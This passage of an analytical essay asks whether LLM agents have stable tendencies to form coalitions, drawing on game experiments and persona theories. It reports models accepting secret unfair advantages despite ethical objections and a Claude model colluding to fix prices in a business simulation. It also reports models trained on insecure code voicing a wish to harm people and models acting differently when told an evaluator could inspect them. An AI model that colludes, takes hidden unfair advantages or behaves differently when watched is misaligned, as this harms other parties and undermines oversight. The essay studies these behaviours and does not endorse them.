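The simulation is also a weak test of coalition-forming, because the researchers chose the three partners in advance. The agents negotiated what the coalition would do, but they couldn't leave it or exclude a party.

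### Training rational and moral preferences

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did test trained models under different prompts. They trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The "moral" version learned to give equal weight to that payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy:

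½ × (own payoff, given what the other is likely to do) + ½ × (own payoff, if both act alike)

Each example contained the full calculation. In one of them, two cooperators get 81 each and two defectors 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and the player it betrays gets 34. A rational second mover always defects, as in any prisoner's dilemma. The example assumes that 28% of second movers cooperate after cooperation and 11% after defection, so the first mover compares:

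- Cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16
- Defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

Cooperating first and then defecting as second mover is therefore the rational answer here. After training, the models cooperated at these rates in six versions of the game:

| Model | As first mover | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
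| Rational | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Training clearly changed the models' behaviour, but the rational version didn't fully learn the intended preference. It always cooperated as first mover, even though defecting would have earned it more according to its stated beliefs about the other player. Lu and colleagues note that cooperation was the best first move in many of the training examples. The model may have learned this as a habit.

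They also tried describing the two preferences in the system prompt of the original GPT-4o. Cooperation remained high under both descriptions and didn't change with the payoffs as the preferences required. They conclude that prompts affect only surface behaviour. But the prompts contained no procedure for making decisions, while the training examples contained hundreds of worked calculations. A prompt with the same instructions and a few examples would have been a fairer comparison.

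Training for one preference can also make a model more sensitive to a label. In a test about self-driving cars, the models were asked to imagine travelling with either a coworker or a family member, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. The rational version's average rating was 87.5 with the coworker and 20 with the family member, compared with 71 and 66 for the original GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with self-interest. However, the model would be a passenger in both cases, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff would have no reason to rate them differently.

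For the closest test of a changed prompt, Lu and colleagues repeated Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment on a smaller scale, with its two sets of instructions. Two copies of each model played each other, and these are their average prices in the last 20 of 300 rounds (the competitive price was again 1.47):

| Model | Text that stresses profits | Text that mentions undercutting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
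| GPT-4o before training | 1.838 | 1.528 | 0.310 |
| Rational | 1.726 | 1.475 | 0.252 |
| Moral | 1.639 | 1.436 | 0.203 |

The instructions still affected both trained models, but their effect was about a fifth smaller for the rational version and a third smaller for the moral one than for the original model. With only three runs per condition, it is uncertain how much of this reduction would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

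The difference between the rational version's prices under the two texts also depended on its partner, falling from 0.252 against a copy of itself to 0.173 against the moral version. This drop is larger than the one Lu and colleagues achieved by training GPT-4o to be rational. Since the pricing game has only two firms, it can't show whether training would also make a model's choice between possible allies more stable.

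## Is coalition-forming a property of the model?

Training made GPT-4o's prices depend less on the wording of its instructions, but the wording still mattered. A sceptic can go further and deny that a model has any stable tendency to form coalitions. The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. A model's willingness to ally, defect or exclude changes sharply with certain features of the prompt.
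2. Those features are irrelevant to the choice.
3. If this willingness were a stable property of the model, it would show itself despite irrelevant changes.

If all three are true, coalition-forming is not a stable property of the model.

If coalition-forming were a property of the model, it would be a *disposition*, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Things can have a disposition without showing it, as sugar is soluble even when dry. A model's weights do nothing between games, so they could contain loyalty or treachery only as a disposition. If the sceptic is right, we learn little about how a model will treat its partners under one wording by testing it under another.

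### Shifts that are small or absent

Some models hardly react to a change that strongly affects others. A bulleted persona made GPT-5.2 mostly defect but had little effect on DeepSeek V3.2. But GPT-5.2 was fairly steady when Ye and colleagues changed only how the prompt presented earlier rounds, with most shifts in cooperation below ten points. Other effects shrink when a choice means giving something up, as the effect of a bare group label did in Chen's experiments.

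The sceptic can reply that one prompt change may have no effect on a model while another has a large effect. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the secret hint every time under all four wordings that raised no ethical concerns. But when Zeng and Rudzicz stopped attributing the offer to the game's designer, its acceptance of the secret channel fell from 100% to zero. A model that looks steady may therefore not have been tested with a wording that changes its behaviour.

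This reply supports the argument only for models that have shifted sharply. A steady model might still shift under some untested wording, but that possibility is a reason to run more tests, not evidence that the model has no stable tendency. The sceptic has to make the case separately for each model and each kind of choice.

### Which features are irrelevant?

Many of the prompt changes that alter a model's choice of coalition partners are relevant to that choice. A group's name can help a player guess whom others will pick, and a persona or a new objective changes what the operator is asking for.

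Ye and colleagues distinguish between context-relevant and context-irrelevant changes. In their simulated social network, they varied how strongly the initial connections linked agents with similar opinions, and a measure of how much like-minded agents interacted rose from 0.142 to 0.287. They don't count this as fragility, because one could expect a real network to behave the same way. Turning a paragraph into a bulleted list is a context-irrelevant change, so it should make no difference.

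The sceptic can drop all the doubtful cases and rely on the bulleted list, which affects GPT-5.2 more than most personas do. This makes the second premise much safer, but it leaves less evidence about coalitions because the list experiments used a two-player game. In the closest test with groups, Chen reworded the prompt in plain prose, which removed the history effect only in some of the weaker models.

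Calling a word irrelevant to a model's choice also assumes something about what the model is trying to do, which is part of what the sceptic and the opponent disagree about. An agent that only wants points has no use for the information that a secret tool is "unfair", but for an agent that wants to play fairly, that may be the most important word in the offer. Layout and close paraphrase avoid this problem because they don't matter to either kind of agent.

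### Packed glass and if-then patterns

A model could have a stable tendency to form alliances that some wordings suppress, just as a glass in thick packing is still fragile even though it doesn't break when someone drops it. This is an objection to the third premise, that a stable property would be visible despite irrelevant changes.

The comparison is limited. We know how packing protects a glass, we can predict which materials will work, and we can take the glass out. But nobody predicted that bullet points would make GPT-5.2 defect. If any contrary result can be explained as "packing" after the fact, no result can count against the tendency to form coalitions.

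Human personality offers a better objection. In 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, a central work in the *person-situation debate* over how far traits or circumstances explain what people do. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, set out a theory that responds to the problems the book raised, and Mischel (2009) looks back on both in *From Personality and Assessment (1968) to Personality Science, 2009*. According to the theory, people differ in which expectations, goals and feelings come to mind easily, and in how features of a situation trigger them. This produces a stable pattern of the form "if A, then she does X, but if B, then she does Y". Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Personality Traits* gives the example of someone who shuts down when a teacher criticises them but argues back when a close friend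 does.

An average hides such patterns. Suppose Cleo allies with former partners in 80% of games and with strangers in 20%, while Dan does the reverse. If half of their games are with former partners, both form alliances 50% of the time. If the share of former partners is 90%, their overall rates are:

- Cleo: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%
- Dan: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

Neither of them has changed. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that Cleo had become friendlier and Dan less so.

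A *conditional disposition* is a tendency, like Cleo's or Dan's, to act differently in different kinds of situation. It makes the third premise false as stated, because a change of situation can alter the behaviour without altering the disposition. The sceptic can repair the premise by requiring the same behaviour whenever the *kind* of situation is the same. A change in behaviour when prose is turned into a bulleted list is then a problem again, unless prose and lists count as different kinds of situation. A model that always defected when it saw a list would be predictable, but it would be responding to lists rather than to allies.

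### Four positions

There are at least four ways to answer the question of whether coalition-forming is a property of the model.

| Position | Claim |
|---|---|
| General trait | The model is more or less inclined to form coalitions in situations of every kind |
| Conditional disposition | The model reliably forms coalitions in some kinds of situation and not in others |
| Role-play | The tendency belongs to the character that the model portrays |
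| Measurement failure | The available tests don't yet allow a verdict |

The best evidence that coalition-forming is a general trait of a model comes from models that keep making the same choice under pressure. Zeng and Rudzicz offered four models the secret channel ten times within one conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer, even as the strategic arguments for accepting grew stronger. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer despite increasingly strong ethical objections. One possible reading is that Claude is principled and the other two are unscrupulous.

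But Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 almost always refused the channel when the first offer raised ethical concerns. The two sets of objections were worded differently, which may explain part of the contrast. The models may also have kept accepting because they had already accepted. Such a tendency to stick to earlier choices could keep a model out of an alliance as easily as in one. A general trait is more plausible for a model like GPT-5 Nano, which defected in Affonso's games almost regardless of what its partner did.

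A model's favouritism can depend on the situation, so models that score alike in one situation can differ in another. In Chen's live games with a stake, gpt-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all showed almost no favouritism. After a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, astra and Sonnet 5.5 strongly favoured their own group, but Opus 5.5 hardly did.

Models can also react to the same event in opposite ways. After the other group attacked, gpt-4o favoured its own group by 2.4 points more than before, and gpt-5.1 by 2.0 points less. Chen found no general effect across all the models, so looking only at the overall result would miss both reactions.

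If-then patterns of behaviour are most informative when they point to a motive. Mendoza-Denton and Mischel report in *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception* that people use someone's stable if-then pattern to infer what that person wants, and judge their character on that basis. For example, a player who drops allies only when they stop being useful probably wants points. Unlike a list of past choices, this guess also applies to situations nobody has yet observed.

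In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the *simulator*, which is the language model together with the procedure for choosing its words, from the characters it produces, which they call *simulacra*. A character can appear to have goals and loyalties, but they consider it inappropriate to attribute these to the simulator. They also think there is no true self behind the characters, since "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, if GPT-4o appears to betray its allies, the disloyalty should be attributed to the character it is playing and not to the model.

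This easily explains why personas change a model's play, but it seems to explain less well why models without an assigned persona also have habits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. On this view, a model without a persona in the prompt is still playing a character, and its habits are the Assistant's.

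Marks and colleagues' best evidence is about how training carries over to new situations. Models trained to write insecure code also start to express a wish to harm people, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same in both cases, but only someone who inserts flaws without being asked seems malicious. They infer that training changes the model's picture of what kind of character the Assistant is.

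It is less clear how far this explains alliances. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise a business's profit and colluded with other sellers to fix prices. The collusion might come from the Assistant's own character or from its idea of how to carry out the task. They also leave open whether some of a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from outside any character.

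Inconsistent behaviour is a problem for this position too. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model that contradicts itself about simple arithmetic is trying to portray the Assistant and failing. That may be right, but no behaviour could count against the theory if everything that fits the character is attributed to the character and everything else to a bad performance. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a model was trained on stories about human characters and its Assistant picked up their arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. It is hard to think of a character in the original training text whom these quirks would suit. The Assistant may have acquired them because the model treats it as one more character in a story, but this explanation no longer requires the Assistant to have a coherent personality.

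Others attribute the tendency to the instance of the model running in a single conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses *persona vectors*, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to traits, and suggests that a combination of them specifies how a running instance tends to behave. One model could then have many sets of dispositions at once, one for each conversation.

The role-play position is also closer to the idea of a conditional disposition than it first appears. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. The speaker's behaviour can vary, but persona and situation together should predict it. If so, the Assistant has conditional dispositions of its own. A player whom the Assistant shuts out of an alliance loses the same number of points whether these dispositions belong to the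 character or to the model, so an operator who always uses the Assistant has little practical reason to care which it is.

**A measurement failure.** The fourth position accepts the sceptic's evidence but not the conclusion. An unreliable measurement doesn't show that the model has no tendency to form coalitions. Ye and colleagues make a similar argument about simulating societies with language models. They want researchers to state a claim, vary the set-up, and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. The claim that two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate would be sensitive to implementation, because whether they cooperate depends on the layout of the persona. The model may still have other stable tendencies.

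The comparison with a scale is imperfect. We can put the parcel on a better scale, but we can't observe a model's choice without a prompt, and every prompt has some wording and layout. We therefore have to look for a pattern that holds across many wordings, since no single wording can reveal the model's real inclination.

### A rule that fits every result

The claim that a model has a conditional disposition to form coalitions may be too easy to defend. If a model accepts an alliance under one wording and refuses it under another, one can say that it has a stable tendency to accept in the first kind of situation and refuse in the second. If a third wording produces an unexpected result, one can add a third kind of situation, and so on until the "disposition" only restates the results.

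If a model gives a fixed answer of yes or no to each of six versions of an offer, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of answers. The claim that the model has a conditional disposition fits all 64 if every version may count as its own kind of situation. Suppose instead that only one feature matters, such as whether the offer contains the word "unfair". The model then has one answer for offers with the word and one for offers without it, which allows only 2² = 4 patterns. If the model's answers match one of these four, that is evidence for the claim, because the other 60 patterns would have contradicted it.

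A conditional disposition therefore has to predict choices under frames that nobody used to infer it. The test has four steps:

1. Observe the model under some frames and write down a rule.
2. Decide in advance how the rule classifies other frames.
3. Predict the model's choices under those frames, then collect them.
4. Compare the rule with simple guesses, such as "it always refuses".

The last step matters because a model may refuse almost everything in the new frames. A complicated rule would then look successful just because it often predicted refusal.

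The same test applies to the other positions. A general trait is a rule without conditions. A theory about the Assistant's character has to predict what that character would do in a game it hasn't played. Marks and colleagues accept this demand, since they say that understanding the Assistant's psychology helps predict its behaviour in unseen situations. Passing the test would also answer the complaint about measurement, at least for the frames that the predictions covered.

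### A model that refuses unfair offers

Two rules might explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused the openly unfair offers but accepted the neutral ones about half the time or more:

- **Word rule:** the model refuses if the offer calls the tool unfair, and otherwise accepts.
- **Hostility rule:** the model refuses if the offer uses any language of unfairness or of fighting other players, and otherwise accepts.

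Both rules fit the two wordings they are based on. Zeng and Rudzicz also tested other offers, including tools open to everyone, and the table compares the rules with those results. The two percentages are acceptance rates for the channel and the hint, except in the last two rows, where they are for a fair analysis tool and a fair guidance tool.

| Offer | Word rule | Hostility rule | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B |
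|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer not mentioned | Refuse | Refuse | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| "Unfair" removed, hostile language kept | Accept | Refuse | 0%, 0% | 0%, 86% |
| Ethical concerns added | Refuse | Refuse | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Fair tools, with an assurance of fairness | Accept | Accept | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Fair tools, neutral wording | Accept | Accept | 0%, 37% | 0%, 0% |

If a rate above 50% counts as acceptance, the word rule correctly predicts 4 of Claude's ten results and the hostility rule predicts 6. Guessing that the model always refuses predicts all 10. For Qwen, which also has ten results, both rules and the same guess each predict 7. Neither rule beats the guess for either model, although both rules sounded reasonable and the guess is clearly wrong about the neutral offers.

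This comparison is somewhat harsh, since the fair tools are different tools, not just the old ones redescribed. Still, a rule for when a model refuses unfair advantages should also predict how the model responds to fair ones. Zeng and Rudzicz suggest that models refuse once an offer contains enough obvious signs of harm. This explanation resembles the hostility rule and fits Claude's answers to all six versions of the secret offers, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it doesn't explain why Claude refused the fair tools.

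One possible rule is that Claude accepts a tool only if it gives a private advantage and the offer contains no warning signs. This rule fits the majority response to the channel and to both kinds of fair tool, and falls one point short of a majority for the neutral hint (49%). But the rule was written after these results were known, so fitting them doesn't support it. A better test would be whether it predicts Claude's response to something new, such as a neutrally worded private tool that is plainly useless.

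A conditional rule did better with some newer models. Zeng and Rudzicz first made unfair and neutral offers without mentioning an observer. They then added a sentence saying that an external evaluator either could or could not inspect the decision. Two tools, two wordings and two versions of the sentence give eight new results for each model. The rule in the table below predicts that the model will do what it mostly did with the same offer before the evaluator was mentioned.

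| Model | Same choice as before | Always accepts | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

GPT-5.5 passes this test. It mostly refused unfair offers and always accepted neutral ones, whatever the prompt said about an evaluator. This is good evidence of a conditional disposition, though only over a narrow range, because the only change to the prompts was an added sentence about the evaluator. GPT-5.6 Sol's one exception was the unfair hint, which it accepted in 68% of trials at first but in only 36% when the evaluator could see its decision. For Sonnet 5, merely mentioning an evaluator had a larger effect than the difference between unfair and neutral wording, so a rule based on that difference failed.

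### A model that copies its group

Chen calls gpt-6-astra "a pure conformist", and the scripted histories allow a fairly demanding test of this. Astra favoured its own group after seeing each group favour itself, and split the points evenly after seeing everyone do so. From these two results alone, we couldn't tell whether astra was copying its group or had a preference for its own group that it showed only when others showed theirs.

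The reversed script, in which members of astra's own group favoured the other group, separates these explanations. If astra copies them, it should favour the other group too, whereas a hidden preference for its own side would not lead it to do so. Astra did favour the other group. Because this choice goes against the usual idea of group loyalty, predicting it correctly supports the copying rule more than another correct prediction of "refuse" would.

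When an individual's record conflicted with the group's behaviour, astra sided with the generous outsider, contrary to the rule. Chen therefore adds that an individual's reputation can override what the group does. This is sensible, but the same result can't confirm the addition because Chen made it to account for that result.

Chen then tested the account in new situations. In one, the agents learned that a member of their group had cheated. In 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the cheat's share fell to nothing, but favouritism towards uninvolved members changed by less than one point. One would expect this if agents judge individuals by their own records and the group by what its members usually do. The account failed in the shared-prize case. Chen revised it so that only repeated behaviour sets a norm, and it now predicts that agents will become more generous to the group if several members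 share their winnings over many rounds.

Another result shows how easily the copying explanation can be made to fit any outcome. Agents could pay one of their ten points to disavow the cheat publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share that paid fell by 56 to 81 percentage points in three models, to 44% in gpt-4.1, 42% in gpt-4o and 8% in o3. Chen interprets this as agents following the group. When the group condemned the cheating, agents that copy should have paid to condemn it too, but the share that paid also fell in the stronger models, from 100% to 67%. Chen's explanation is that the group had already spoken for them. This is plausible, since paying to repeat what others have said achieves little. But if the share had stayed at 100%, that would also have counted as conformity, so the result after condemnation can't support the copying explanation.

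Claude Opus 5.5 fails the simple version of the test, because it followed the reversed script but hardly followed the polarized one. A script with three groups could test whether this is due to a reluctance to favour its own side. In that script, Opus 5.5 would see its own group favour a second group over a third. If reluctance is the reason, it should copy this preference, because doing so doesn't favour its own side.

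It is odd to call copying a disposition to form coalitions, even where it passes the test. With the same weights, astra was even-handed in the live games and partisan after a history of favouritism. The way astra responds to the behaviour it observes seems stable, but whether that leads to a coalition depends on the other players.
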